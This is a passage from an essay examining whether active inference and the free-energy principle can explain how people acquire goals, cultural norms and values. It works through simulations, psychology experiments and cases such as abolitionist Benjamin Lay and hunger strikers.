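*Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) tested the counting rule on a simulated frozen lake of nine tiles. The agent starts in one corner and has up to 15 moves. A Frisbee lies on one of two tiles and there is a hole in the other. An agent given a preference that made the Frisbee nearly 3,000 times as probable as the hole scored 99.9 out of 100 on average. An agent with no preferences scored 50, because it ended up in the hole as often as at the Frisbee.

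The researchers then gave the agent equal starting counts for every outcome and let it learn its preferences from what happened. In some runs it came across the hole first. Once it fell in, it could not get out, so it kept observing the hole and over several episodes came to prefer being there. Sajid and colleagues describe this agent as concluding "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes". In other runs the agent kept finding the Frisbee and learned to prefer that.

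They don't regard this as a failure because, in their view, an active inference agent succeeds if it develops and maintains a consistent way of behaving, whatever a designer wanted. They also argue that outcomes an agent can achieve are suitable preferences because these outcomes support its viability in its environment. This does no harm in the simulation, since the hole doesn't hurt the agent. If falling in were fatal, the agent would need a preference against holes before its first visit, and it could not get one by counting. An agent that learns preferences this way therefore also needs fixed ones to keep it alive.

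Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) scaled up the method in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*. Their agents first moved at random to learn how the environment worked. The researchers then froze that knowledge, so any later change in behaviour had to come from the preferences. After each episode, an agent added the states it had visited to its counts. On a larger frozen lake without rewards, the results depended on how often the researchers rearranged the map.

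| Map changes | Behaviour of agents that learned preferences over states |
|---|---|
| Never | They kept to a small part of the lake and grew more confident in their preferences |
| Every 20 steps | They explored most widely and took long routes |
| Every step | They went straight to one of two favourite places, however the map had changed |

The researchers also put agents in a small three-dimensional room with grey walls and red and green tiles on the floor. The agents came to strongly prefer looking at the grey walls, and those that started an episode beside a wall stayed there. The paper attributes this partly to how quickly the counts for grey built up and partly to how well the agents could predict what they would see.

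This is the dark room problem again, and Friston's reply works only if evolution has fixed the agent's expectations. An agent that learns its preferences by counting what it encounters will come to prefer a dull place if it stays there long enough. The 2021 paper acknowledges part of this problem, which is that designers who use the method give up control over what the agent will want. It advises against using the method for autonomous vehicles.

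Restricting what an agent counts can give it more useful preferences. Ovalle and Lucas (2020), in *Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control*, trained an agent to play Flappy Bird, a game in which the player flaps a bird through gaps between pipes. The agent never saw the game's score. It received a signal that read 1 while it was still in the game and 0 when it was not, and it based its preferences on how often each reading had occurred. Even an incompetent bird lasts between 19 and 62 time steps, so most of the agent's early readings were 1. If 19 readings out of 20 are 1, for instance, another 1 carries 0.05 nats of surprise and a 0 carries 3.00. The agent learned to avoid the pipes because hitting one led to the rare reading. As it survived longer, readings of 1 became even more common, which strengthened its preference for staying in the game.

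The bird learned to want to survive from frequencies alone, which is an elegant result. But Ovalle and Lucas chose which signal it tracked, and they say it remains unclear how to decide what should count as an artificial agent's internal state. If the bird had counted pipe colours instead, it would have learned to want green. Survival is also the kind of goal that evolved priors already explain well.

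Research on learned preferences has moved slowly. In December 2025, Torresan and colleagues still left learning preferences through counts for future work.

### Boredom and longing

The counting rule predicts that people will like what they are used to, and up to a point they do. In the 1960s the psychologist Robert Zajonc found that people came to like stimuli more when he showed them repeatedly. *Preferences need inferences* (Van de Cruys, Bervoets and Moors, 2022) reviews later work on this finding, some of which fits the counting rule surprisingly well. Liking depends more on how often people have seen something relative to the other items in a set than on the number of times they have seen it. The counting rule also uses proportions, so eight meals of one kind matter more out of ten than out of a thousand.

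But a large meta-analysis in 2017 found that in most studies, liking rose with repetition and then fell. Under the counting rule, eating the same food again can only increase the agent's preference for it. The fall is hard to measure because the order of the items affects people's ratings, and averaging can hide the shape of each person's curve. These studies also tested brief exposure to things like pictures and sounds, so their results may not apply to careers, though people can also come to dislike a job after years of doing it.

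Proponents could try to explain boredom through epistemic value. The agent has nothing left to learn about the first food but can still learn something about the second. Suppose one meal of the second food is worth 0.19 nats of information, the same as the forager's first visit to a new patch. This raises the agent's chance of choosing it from 10 per cent to about 12 per cent. Curiosity this weak does little to offset a preference built up over eight meals, and that preference keeps growing.

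The counting rule also doesn't distinguish what people choose from what they put up with. A prisoner who has spent ten years in a cell has a very high count for it, even though he wants to leave. A modeller could add to the counts only after good experiences, or add more for better ones. The nurse's counts would then grow on days when a patient recovered and hardly at all while she sat in traffic. This rule would be much more sensible but, as Junker and colleagues warned, the rule itself would then explain much of what she values. If innate needs determine which experiences are good, learned goals still serve drives. Otherwise, the theory still has to explain what makes an experience good.

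The counting rule has as much trouble explaining why people want things they have never had. An outcome that never occurs loses its share of the count as others accumulate, so a person should want it less the longer she goes without it. The sodium-starved rats behaved differently. Salt had come after the lever every time, yet they learned to avoid it. They then wanted it as soon as their bodies needed it, although nothing had been added to any count. Innate needs can explain the rats' behaviour, and why a lonely child who has never had a friend longs for one, but not why a teenager from a landlocked town badly wants to become a marine biologist. A modeller could count any films she has seen about the sea, and her daydreams about it, as experiences, but she looked for the films and has the daydreams because she already wants to be there.

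### Curiosity as a source of goals

Curiosity could lead the teenager towards something new without any preference for it. In the frozen lake simulations, an agent that had no preferences but was learning about its surroundings explored efficiently. It avoided tiles it had already visited, and in later episodes it tried new routes. Sajid and colleagues stress that this differs from moving at random, because the agent goes where it expects to learn something.

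There is something to learn almost everywhere, so a theory of curiosity has to explain why people pursue one thing and ignore another. Van de Cruys, Bervoets and Moors compare several answers. In the mid-twentieth century, Daniel Berlyne proposed that people like things of medium complexity. George Loewenstein argued in 1994 that curiosity comes from noticing a gap in one's knowledge, and Paul Silvia added in 2005 that people must also feel able to close it. Van de Cruys and colleagues think the best way to reconcile these views is to say that people are drawn to progress in learning. Medium difficulty often appeals because progress is usually fastest there. Television static is unpredictable, but people soon lose interest in it because they don't get better at predicting it.

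Some experiments support this. Infants prefer sequences of sights and sounds that are neither too predictable nor too unpredictable given their past experience. In studies from the 1970s and early 1980s, adults who could choose a task's difficulty tended to pick a medium level, where they were least sure whether they would succeed.

Di Paolo, White and colleagues (2024), in *Active inference goes to school*, describe a mechanism for acquiring new goals that they call error dynamics. An agent tracks how fast it is reducing its prediction errors and compares this with how fast it expected to. When it does better than expected, it feels good, and the plans it is following gain precision, so it is more likely to follow them again. When progress slows, those plans lose precision and the agent tries something else. For example, a keen Sudoku player chooses puzzles she can only just solve and moves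 on to harder ones once she has mastered them.

This could make two similar people diverge. Suppose both sisters help on a ward for a month at seventeen. At first, each is wrong four times in ten about whether a patient is in pain. By the end of the month, the future nurse is wrong only twice in ten, while her sister has not improved. The future nurse has enjoyed the month and wants to come back, and coming back gives her more practice. Over the years, a small difference in aptitude could grow into a large difference in how they spend their lives. Unlike counting, this doesn't depend on pure luck. A researcher could test it by measuring how fast people improve at several activities and predicting which of them they will take up.

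It explains less well why people stay with an activity. Di Paolo and colleagues note that even the best plan eventually stops working, as when a rich foraging area runs out of food. Someone who cared only about progress would leave each activity when her progress slowed, which seems more like a series of hobbies than a vocation. A defender can fairly reply that there is always more medicine to learn, and that some nurses are still learning after thirty years. But there is also always more to learn in law, chess and gardening, so this doesn't explain why a nurse would refuse to exchange nursing for one of them.

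A more serious problem is that curiosity alone gives an agent no reason to prefer good outcomes to bad ones. The agent without preferences fell into the hole half the time because finding either the hole or the Frisbee revealed where the other was, so it learned as much from each. A nurse motivated only by curiosity would be as interested in a patient's decline as in his recovery, and sometimes more, because she could learn more from unusual complications than from routine cures. A good nurse wants the patient to recover even when she has seen a hundred such recoveries and will learn nothing from this one.

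### Values and habits

A person could acquire goals in all of these ways together. Curiosity might have brought the nurse to the ward, where she found that she improved quickly. Her urge to care for others might have made it pleasant to relieve someone's pain. Years of repetition might then have made her prefer nursing in its own right, independently of the needs that had first made it attractive. This story is plausible, and it is closer to what Allport described than any of its parts alone.

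Sajid, Ball and colleagues simulated two of these parts working together. They let an agent learn both how the lake worked and what to prefer. At first, every tile attracted it because it could learn something from each. After five episodes, it went straight to the hole and hid there. Curiosity had led the agent to try many tiles, and counting had fixed its preference on one, but neither process had made that tile better than the rest. For the nurse, the urge to care has to make some kinds of work better than others, but it favours many kinds, and her choice among them depends on her aptitude and where she happened to spend her time.

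Such an account may be true of many careers, but it leaves out the difference between a value and a habit, which people usually have in mind when they speak of values. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues mention kleptomania as a preference that can develop against a person's own goals. A kleptomaniac may have stolen hundreds of times, and the counting rule would give him as strong a preference for stealing as the nurse has for nursing. But he might well be grateful for a pill that removed the urge to steal, while the nurse would refuse one that stopped her caring about her patients.

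A modeller could represent this by adding a higher level, at which the nurse prefers to be someone who cares about patients and the kleptomaniac prefers not to be a thief. The kleptomaniac cannot have learned this preference by counting his own actions, because he would then have learned that he is a thief and should keep stealing. He more likely learned it from other people, who told him that stealing is wrong.

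## How could the norms and values of a culture become a person's own?

The kleptomaniac in the previous section probably learned from other people that stealing is wrong. Many thieves heard the same thing as children but steal without regret, so hearing about a norm is not enough to make someone care about it. People also follow many norms that nobody has explained to them. Few parents tell a child how far to stand from a stranger, but most children learn the distance that is customary where they live.

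Ramstead, Veissière and Kirmayer (2016), in *Cultural Affordances*, note that by the age of four, children have already absorbed their society's biases about ethnic groups, mostly without adults deliberately teaching them. Children from minority groups typically prefer people from the dominant group to people from their own. The counting rule from the previous section doesn't easily explain this preference, because a minority child may well spend most of her first years among her own group. She seems to give extra weight to some of what she sees.

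### From shared attention to shared expectations

Ramstead and colleagues use the psychologist James Gibson's idea of an affordance, a possibility for action that the surroundings offer to a creature with the right abilities. A dirt road affords walking to anyone who can walk, but a red traffic light affords stopping only to someone who knows what people expect at red lights. Ramstead and colleagues call the road's affordance natural and the light's conventional, and count both as cultural affordances. Only a few of the affordances around a person attract her at any moment. Ramstead and colleagues think children learn which ones matter by joining in activities where people direct one another's attention in customary ways, or "regimes of attention".

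Veissière, Constant and colleagues (2019), in *Thinking through other minds*, turned this idea into the main account of culture within active inference. The title is their name for the process of inferring what other people expect of the world and of anyone in a given situation. They argue that people rely on such expectations more than on any other kind of regularity to predict events and decide how to act.

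The rule about waiting until everyone has food shows how this could work. Suppose a girl eats with her extended family every Sunday. The adults glance at the plates that are still empty and at her grandmother, who never picks up her fork first, and the girl follows their gaze. Because she attends closely to her grandmother, she gives more precision to what her grandmother does and learns more from it. Suppose the girl initially expects to wait zero minutes, with precision 1, and then sees her grandmother wait four minutes. If she gives this observation a precision of 4, she will come to expect a wait of 3.2 minutes. If she gave it a precision of 0.25, as she might if she were watching a stranger in a café, she would expect a wait of only 0.8 minutes.

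One Sunday her brother starts early and the adults frown at him. From this she learns that people usually wait and that the adults expect them to. In time she expects it of herself. A younger cousin then sees her waiting along with the others, and the custom continues although nobody has stated the rule.

There is some evidence that people learn more from some people than from others. *Seven computations of the social brain* (Molapour, Hagan et al., 2021) reports that people facing uncertain decisions conform more to those with better reputations. This fits the idea of precision, but it also fits a simple tendency to copy prestigious people, which researchers in cultural evolution had proposed without reference to free energy.

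It is less clear why the girl would come to expect of herself what others expect of her. She could know exactly what her family expects and see no reason to do it.

### Expecting to be like other people

In *A World Unto Itself*, Vasil, Badcock and colleagues (2020) propose an evolved prior that could fill this gap. They suggest that people evolved to expect their own mental states to match those of other people. People then communicate to gather evidence for this expectation, and the evidence strengthens it. The prior might have evolved among ancestors who had to find food together. One person can catch a hare alone, but two people hunting a stag need to share a goal and know that they share it.

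The best evidence for such a motive comes from infants. They start pointing things out to other people at 9 to 12 months, in every culture where researchers have looked. They are dissatisfied if an adult ignores the gesture, fails to share their emotion, or doesn't look back and forth between them and the object. Apes raised by humans also point occasionally, but only when they want a person to do something for them, such as fetch an object. Infants seem to want agreement itself. Developmental psychologists had described this motive before Vasil and colleagues reviewed the research and recast it in terms of active inference, so the findings are better evidence for the motive than for the free-energy account of it.

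If the proposal is right, it solves the problem of explaining learned goals with evolved priors. A genome cannot specify table manners, but it might specify a drive to agree with other people, and a person would then learn manners from how those people behave. This would explain why adults' manners differ so much between cultures even though infants are so alike everywhere.

A drive to agree doesn't determine who gives way. An infant who points at a dog wants the adult to share her interest, but she isn't offering to share the adult's. Precision might settle the matter at the dinner table, where the girl has vague views about when to eat and her grandmother has firm ones. Some kinds of agreement also cause conflict, as when two children fight because they both want the only swing.

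### Deontic value

Constant, Ramstead and colleagues (2019), in *Regimes of Expectations*, ask why some people wait at a red light at four in the morning when no one is around. They answer that the light gives waiting a "deontic" (duty-related) value, the pull of a cue that signals what people do in that situation. A person who responds to such a cue doesn't have to work out what a driver might be thinking, or what the driver thinks that person is thinking.

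In the model, the cue changes the probability of each plan directly, without the agent first inferring the hidden state of the world. Leaving out a constant that is the same for every plan, the formula is

ln P(plan | cue) = ln P(cue | plan) − G

G is the plan's expected free energy, and P(cue | plan) is how likely the cue is when people follow that plan.

Suppose a woman wants to get home, so G is 1 nat lower for crossing the road than for waiting. With no light, she would cross with a probability of 73 per cent. But in her experience, the light is red with probability 0.9 when people wait and 0.1 when they cross. Seeing a red light therefore adds 2.20 nats in favour of waiting, and she waits with a probability of 77 per cent, even though she wants to get home as much as before.

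Constant and colleagues also explain where such cues come from. They take the counting rule that Sajid and colleagues applied to an agent's preferences and apply it to the environment. Each time someone crosses a lawn at a certain place, the grass wears down a little, and the next person is more likely to see a path. Suppose nine out of ten people so far have taken the path. If the next ten all avoid it, the share who have taken it falls to 45 per cent. If 900 people out of 1,000 had taken it, the same ten would lower the share only from 90 to 89 per cent. Customs with a long history are therefore hard for a few people to change, while a single employee who refuses to follow a new office's custom might end it.

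Constant and colleagues set up their model on a grid of 64 squares, each of which can look red or green, with an agent that prefers green. They use the grid only to define their terms, and did not simulate any agents or fit the model to data from people. They call the model "purely theoretical" and leave it to future work to simulate several agents that shape a shared environment.

Constant and colleagues rely on older experiments. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines matched a fourth, after his accomplices had all given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the group in about a third of their answers, although the task was easy. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard showed in 1955 that the wish for approval explained only part of this, because people also treat the judgements of others as evidence. In a 2012 study by Thomas Morgan and colleagues, people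 followed a majority more when it was large and when they doubted their own ability. Constant and colleagues interpret the wish for approval as a preference, the use of others' judgements as information seeking, and the size of the majority as a count.

This is a reasonable interpretation, but the experiments were not designed to test it. Constant and colleagues themselves discuss a similar Bayesian model by Ulf Toelch and Raymond Dolan, which can explain the effect of norms on perception without deontic cues. Zefferman and Smaldino (2020) are not convinced that the free-energy principle will help combine models of culture with models of cognition. They point out that both fields have long traditions of modelling, and say it would take "a bit more math" to show that the principle can join them.

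Researchers have simulated a few related processes. In one simulation by Friston and Chris Frith, two artificial birds sang to each other and their expectations converged, but both had the same model of birdsong from the start. *A formal model of interpersonal inference* applies active inference to choices in which a person's preferences depend on what she believes about herself and others. Neither simulation shows how someone's history could give them a cultural value they didn't start with. The evidence for thinking through other minds comes mostly from studies of real people that psychologists did for other reasons. There has been very little simulation of it and no direct test.

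Even if experiments supported the conformity model, it would mainly explain compliance. Constant and colleagues say that deontic value doesn't depend on an agent's prior preferences. The woman at the red light, for example, waits because of the light and would cross if it were out of order. By the standard of the first section, waiting is one of her values only if she would do it for its own sake.

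Constant and colleagues' discussion of the ultimatum game has the same difficulty. One player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Chimpanzees accept almost any offer, but people often reject unequal ones. Constant and colleagues attribute this to people's reliance on others and on cues in their surroundings. But a woman who turns down one dollar out of ten already knows exactly what each player would receive, so she has nothing to find out. She seems to mind the unfairness enough to pay a dollar, and the model would have to include that among her preferences.

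### Keeping other people predictable

The psychologists Jordan Theriault, Liane Young and Lisa Feldman Barrett offer a different reason for conforming in their 2021 account of the "sense of should". The brain uses energy to deal with prediction errors, and other people are one of the main sources of them. Someone who does what others expect usually gets a reaction she can predict. If she does something else, they may be confused or angry, and she will have to work out what they will do next. On this account, to feel that one should do something is to anticipate the discomfort of violating other people's expectations.

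Suppose a monk attends a wedding where everyone else is drinking. If he conforms because he expects to be like the people around him, he will drink too. If he conforms to keep them predictable, as Theriault and colleagues propose, he will refuse, because the guests expect monks to refuse and would be startled if he drank. Most monks would refuse, which favours Theriault and colleagues' account over a simple drive to be like others. Constant and colleagues could also explain his refusal by treating his robe as a cue to what "someone like me" does.

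The sense of should also explains why a person might feel uneasy about breaking a rule she thinks is silly, but it explains less well why people disapprove of others who break rules. Suppose a man has started eating before everyone else at nineteen dinners out of twenty. If he does it again, his friends' surprise is only 0.05 nats, but if he waits, it is 3.00 nats. To keep his friends' behaviour predictable, he should go on being rude. Theriault and colleagues could reply that he was unpredictable before his friends knew him well. This would explain disapproval that fades as people get used to him, but families can disapprove of a relative's manners for decades.

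Other research supports the general idea that people care about predicting each other. *Decision-Making in Repeated Games*, a review from December 2025, argues that reducing uncertainty about other people is valuable in itself, because people explore each other's intentions even when this brings no reward and carries some risk. But wanting to understand others doesn't always make people conform. A teenager who wants to know how strict her parents are can learn a lot by breaking her curfew. *Neurophysiological correlates of interpersonal discrepancy and social adjustment*, a paper on pairs of people who make decisions together, notes that people tend to converge even without instructions or rewards. The sense of should, an evolved prior for agreement, and deontic value could each explain this about equally well.

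### Scripts and life stories

Much of what a person learns from a culture concerns whole sequences of events, such as a restaurant meal or a funeral. *A Variational Approach to Scripts* (Albarracin, Constant and colleagues, 2021) models these sequences as scripts, which are both something a person knows and part of the social order that people maintain by acting on them. The paper adopts the psychologist Robert Abelson's idea that, to act on a script, a person must know it, meet a situation that calls for it and then "enter" it. The last condition matters for values because a person can know a script and still decline to enter it, as an atheist at a funeral may know the prayers but choose not to say them.

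Scripts can also extend over a lifetime. In *Narrative as active inference*, Bouizegarene, Ramstead and colleagues (2024) give the example of a widely shared story about how life goes: get a job, marry, buy a house, have children. They say that the expectations in such a story become goals, and that people make the story true by pursuing them. This is probably how many people come to want a house. But someone can expect to follow the usual course and dread it, and some people leave town to avoid it. Bouizegarene and colleagues don't claim that active inference explains everything people do with stories, and they expect every cultural model to need revision eventually.

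### Harmful norms

The philosopher Matteo Colombo objected to the "thinking through other minds" account in *Maladaptive social norms, cultural progress, and the free-energy principle* (2020), one of 29 commentaries on it in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. He argues that the free-energy principle treats the value of an outcome as equivalent to its probability. If so, following a norm must always be adaptive, since norms make behaviour more probable and reduce uncertainty. But female genital cutting, open defecation, binge drinking and revenge are all norms in some communities, and they harm the people who follow them.

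Proponents might reply, Colombo suggests, that communities try out bad norms as part of a longer search for good ones, so that uncertainty rises for a while but eventually falls. He objects that this seems to assume that cultures improve over time. Rising life expectancy and growing resistance to racism may support that assumption, but climate change, which harmful norms help to sustain, counts against it. He concludes that the account of culture can explain only adaptive norms if it depends on the free-energy principle. Without that dependence, it can also explain harmful norms and still keep the useful idea that norms reduce uncertainty.

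Colombo's objection succeeds against the claim that whatever is common is good for people. It is weaker against active inference models with a separate preference distribution, because an agent in those models can live among norms it dislikes, just as the agent that preferred red lived in a blue world. An agent may also prefer things that are not good for its survival or reproduction.

Revenge shows how such a model could explain a harmful norm. Suppose someone has killed a man's brother, and the man's preferences give probability 0.9 to having his neighbours' respect and 0.1 to having their contempt. If he takes revenge, he expects respect with probability 0.9, so the risk is zero. If he does nothing, he expects respect with probability 0.2, and the risk is 1.36 nats. By the usual rule, he takes revenge about 80 per cent of the time. The other family then faces the same choice. Everyone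 would be safer without the feud, but each man satisfies his own preferences better by continuing it.

The model explains why the feud lasts without implying that it benefits anyone. The second half of Colombo's dilemma therefore applies, at least in part, because the men's preferences and their neighbours' reactions provide the explanation, and the general principle about persistence adds nothing. The model also leaves open whether the man values revenge. He may hate the idea and want only to appear in the village without shame. Revenge would then be a learned way to gain the respect of others, which people may well have an innate need for.

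Veissière and colleagues replied to all the commentaries in *TTOM in action* (2020), whose title abbreviates "thinking through other minds". They maintain that the free-energy principle can capture essential elements of human adaptation, and they treat the criticisms as pointing to useful refinements. They say they are working on ways to include how pleasant or unpleasant feelings are, differences between individuals, and history. Explaining harmful norms would require these additions. A village's history can explain why it has a norm of revenge when the next valley doesn't, and a model with unpleasant feelings could represent how the norm harms the people who follow it. But relying more on feelings and history leaves less for minimising free energy to explain.

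Van de Cruys and Heylighen (2020) agree that the account has "dark implications" that its proponents had not brought out. They recommend looking at the fitness of the whole social system rather than of individuals or single ideas. On that view, a caste system could last because it maintains itself well, regardless of how it affects most of its members.

Albarracin, de Jager and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers*, apply a similar idea to power. A simple story such as "us versus them" greatly reduces uncertainty, which makes it attractive even to people it harms. Such a story is most effective when people stop seeing it as one of several and make it part of their model of the world. This might help to explain why some minority children prefer the dominant group, since nobody had to persuade them to.

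### What people do and what they approve of

Colombo also objects that Veissière and colleagues blur a distinction that most theories of norms depend on, between a person's belief that most people around her do something, her belief that most of them think one ought to do it, and her own desire to go along. Constant and colleagues do conflate these. They define "what one should do" as the most likely action of a typical person in that situation. In a city where most people cross on red but think it wrong, this definition implies that one should cross on red.

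Experiments show that believing something is common affects people differently from believing that others approve of it. In 2007, the psychologist Wesley Schultz and colleagues told households in California how much electricity their neighbours used on average. Households that had been using more than average cut down, but those that had been using less began to use more. When the researchers drew a smiling face on the message to households with low consumption, as a sign of approval, the increase almost disappeared.

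People don't always do what others approve of. Cristina Bicchieri and Erte Xiao found in 2009 that when people had to divide money with a stranger, and were given conflicting information about what others had done and what others thought right, they tended to follow what others had done. An active inference model could include both kinds of information as separate observations. It would also need a preference for approval and a way to set the strength of that preference. An innate drive to belong could supply the preference.

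A study of drinking at Princeton University comes closer to showing how a norm becomes someone's own. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller reported in 1993 that students thought they were less comfortable with the drinking on campus than the average student was. Most of them could not have been right. They were thinking through other minds but misjudging them, so a custom could seem to have far more support than it had. Over a semester, the men's own attitudes moved towards what they mistakenly believed to be the norm, while the women's did not.

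Veissière and colleagues would predict the men's change of attitude, which went beyond compliance because the men came to approve more of the drinking. But the women made the same mistake about their fellow students and kept their own opinions. A theory of how people acquire values from their culture has to explain both results, and a general tendency to expect of oneself what others expect explains only the men's change.

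### People who reject a norm

Benjamin Lay was a Quaker in colonial Pennsylvania who thought slavery was a sin, at a time when many prosperous Quakers owned slaves. At a meeting in 1738, he ran a sword through a hollow book containing a bladder of red juice, spattering the people sitting near him with fake blood. The Quakers disowned him. Twenty years later, shortly before he died, their Philadelphia meeting began to act against members who bought and sold slaves.

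Slave-owning was common among the Quakers Lay knew, and most of them accepted it. He should therefore have learned from his surroundings to accept it too. Eck, Gut and their co-authors (2020) argue that the free-energy account cannot explain any norm that emerges within a culture, and a norm against slavery among people who own slaves is a good example.

Proponents have several possible answers. Bouizegarene and colleagues point out that people explore new ways of acting because this prepares them for a changing world. That might explain why someone would try out an unusual opinion, but not why Lay kept the same one for decades, when it was no longer new to him and he knew how people would react.

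A drive to agree with others might help more, because Lay could satisfy it by changing other people's minds. This would explain why reformers campaign so hard instead of keeping their opinions private. But changing his own mind would satisfy the drive just as well, with far less trouble. Since he didn't, he must have held his view with very high precision, and the account has to explain where that precision came from.

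The most promising answer is that Lay took his standard from the culture he was criticising. Quakers taught that all people are equal before God, which is hard to reconcile with owning slaves. An agent that tries to reduce the errors in its model has a reason to remove such a conflict. It could give up slavery, give up the belief in equality, or decide that the belief didn't apply to slaves, as many Quakers did. Minimising error explains why the conflict might bother someone, but not which of these they would choose, because all three would reduce the error. Lay had also lived in Barbados, where he saw what slavery did to people, and pity may have led him to reject it. If so, an innate urge to care for others helped determine which part of his culture he kept.

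Experiments on dissent mostly test what happens after someone has already dissented. About a quarter of Asch's participants never gave in to the group. When one of the accomplices gave the right answer, participants gave wrong answers only about a quarter as often as they had against a unanimous group. Constant and colleagues' model does not easily explain so large an effect. If seven people name the wrong line and one of them switches to the right one, the number giving the wrong answer falls only from seven to six. A model could explain the effect if people treated unanimity as a sign that the answer was beyond doubt, or if they mainly feared being the only one to disagree.

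In a 2018 study of how dissent spreads, Damon Centola and colleagues paid people in online groups to agree on a name for a face in a photograph. Once a group had settled on a name, accomplices began to insist on another. When the accomplices made up about a quarter of the group, the rest usually switched. This fits an account in which people track what others do and adjust. But the accomplices pushed for the new name because the researchers had told them to, much as a simulated agent prefers green because a modeller has written that into its preferences. The Quaker abolitionist Benjamin Lay had no such instructions to oppose slavery, and most of the Quakers who heard the same sermons as he did kept their slaves.

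## Can the theory account for people who give up their lives?

Benjamin Lay lost his place among the Quakers for opposing slavery, but he lived to 77. Other people have died for their convictions, some knowing in advance that they would. They are the hardest case for a theory that derives everything people value from a principle about persistence. The nurse's vocation may be hard to derive, but it keeps her alive. A hunger striker deliberately pursues a goal that takes her out of the states in which a human body can exist.

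A hunger striker's death would not refute the mathematics of the free-energy principle, which implies nothing about things that no longer exist. Problems arise when theorists use the principle to explain motives. *Every body's gotta eat*, a philosophy thesis, points out that a pendulum also returns to a stable pattern after a disturbance, though it does nothing to keep itself going. If "persistence" means only this kind of stability, the principle doesn't explain why people try to stay alive. If it means an active effort to survive, the hunger striker is a counterexample.

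The hunger striker also differs from someone who is suicidal out of despair. In theory, active inference can treat despair mainly as a matter of belief. A hopeless person believes that nothing she does will make things better, so every plan seems to lead to states she doesn't want. That belief is often false, and it can change with time and help. But the striker may like her life and correctly expect to go on liking it if she eats, so the theory has to explain her choice by her preferences.

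### Kin and strangers

Natural selection can explain some sacrifices. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping relatives at one's own expense can spread if

relatedness × benefit to the relatives > cost to the helper

with both benefit and cost measured in offspring. Relatedness is 0.5 between full siblings. Suppose a woman who would have had two children dies saving three siblings, who go on to have two each. The benefit is 0.5 × 6 = 3, which exceeds the cost of 2. An evolved prior in favour of protecting close relatives is therefore no more mysterious than the honeybee's sting. For strangers, relatedness is about zero, so even three hundred of them would add nothing to the left-hand side.

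*The evolution of extreme cooperation via shared dysphoric experiences* describes dying for non-kin as an evolutionary puzzle. It offers a mathematical model in which costly cooperation can evolve if individuals help those with whom they have shared certain experiences. In *Dying for the group*, the anthropologist Whitehouse (2018) suggests this might have mattered when bands of foragers had to stand together in a fight but each member was tempted to run. If each has a 5 per cent chance of dying when they all stand and a 20 per cent chance when they scatter, a disposition to stand with trusted comrades helps most of those who have it, although it kills a few.

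This explains well why people take risks for their comrades. The striker faces a much higher risk for people she may never have met. She may have inherited the same disposition, and a political movement may appeal to it by calling its members brothers and sisters. But selection favoured loyalty to a band and could not have specified her demand or her movement.

### The hunger strike in numbers

The simplest defence of active inference is that a learned preference can outweigh a bodily one. Suppose the hunger striker prefers being fed to being hungry by 3 nats, which means her preferences assign being fed about 20 times the probability of being hungry. She prefers keeping her vow to breaking it by 5 nats, a ratio of about 148. If she knows what each plan will lead to, fasting scores better by 5 − 3 = 2 nats, and under the usual rule she refuses a meal with a probability of 88 per cent. If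 she prefers keeping the vow by only 2 nats, eating scores better by 1 nat, and she eats with a probability of 73 per cent.

To explain her choice rather than just record it, a modeller must fix both numbers beforehand. Biology could help with the first, since an observer could measure how much work she would do for a meal after missing one. For the second, the observer might look at what she has already given up for her cause, such as a job or friends. This is an uncertain guide, because many people would give up a career for a cause but not die for it.

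A hunger strike also involves many refusals, and with an 88 per cent chance of refusing each meal, she has only a 2 per cent chance of refusing thirty in a row. The vow would have to outweigh food by about 3.8 nats to give her an even chance of refusing all thirty. A modeller can avoid this problem by making her choices less random or by treating the whole strike as a single plan, but people do reconsider a fast when someone puts food in front of them.

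The theory has more trouble explaining a hunger striker as her hunger grows. Under the bell-shaped priors that explained thirst, surprise rises with the square of the deficit. If her deficit grows steadily and the surprise reaches 3 nats after three days, it will reach 5.3 after four. Eating then scores better than keeping a vow worth 5 nats, so the model predicts that she gives up by the fourth day, but real hunger strikers have lasted far longer.

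Hunger grows faster than the habit of refusing food. Suppose she refuses three meals a day, and the counting rule, starting from counts of 1 and 1, adds a preference for refusing on top of her vow. After four days, the habit adds 2.6 nats, which is enough to keep her fasting. After five days it adds 2.8, bringing the total with her vow to 7.8, but hunger has risen to 8.3. She therefore eats, one day later than she would have without the habit.

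She might instead become less sensitive to hunger. *How Stress Can Change Our Deepest Preferences* gives a free-energy account of how people get used to stress, in which the preferences themselves change. In the hunger strike, her preference for being fed could lose precision. Its precision would have to fall to a quarter of its original value for the fast to last twice as long. That is possible, but the same process could also weaken her preference for keeping the vow, so an explanation would have to show why it affects only her preference for being fed. It would also require a bodily prior to weaken, which its high precision was meant to prevent.

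A soldier who throws himself on a grenade raises another problem, because he won't live to see whether his comrades survive. If his preferences concern only his own future observations, they can't include his comrades' survival after his death. The modeller therefore has to define his preferences over states of the world, including states he will never observe. Active inference allows this, but the soldier is then trying to bring about a certain world, and saying that he wants to keep his sensations close to what he expects describes his aim poorly.

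### A self that outlives the body

Perhaps the striker is preserving herself, if her self is her movement or the story of her life. *The self-evidencing agent* (Hohwy, 2026) could be used to support this reply. An agent is "self-evidencing" when it maintains its model of itself and the world by using that model to explain what it observes. Hohwy applies the idea to selves, values and meaning, and holds that people can shape their own preferences and even their selves. If the striker's model includes "I am someone who keeps her word", each meal she refuses is evidence for that belief, and eating would be evidence against it.

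Research on "identity fusion", a visceral feeling of oneness with a group, makes this more plausible. According to *Shared Negative Experiences Lead to Identity Fusion via Personal Reflection*, fusion leads to costly sacrifices because it blurs the distinction between acting for the group and acting for oneself. Whitehouse adds that for highly fused people, the group's survival is a form of personal immortality.

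But the word "self" has two meanings in this reply. The free-energy principle concerns a physical system with a boundary, and the striker's model of the world exists in her brain. When she dies, both end, even if her comrades remember her. The movement she identified with may survive, but wanting it to survive is a preference like any other, so the reply amounts to saying that she prefers the movement's survival to her own.

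A life story fits the principle even less well, because a story can be complete. If someone thinks that dying for her cause is the right ending to her life, that thought gives her no reason to go on living. The reply can also accommodate any choice, since eating preserves her body and fasting preserves her story. Hohwy treats self-evidencing as a method developed a priori, from conceptual analysis and mathematics, and says explicitly that it isn't an empirical law. It can help describe either choice, but predicting which one she will make requires separate evidence about which self matters more to her.

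### Groups that persist

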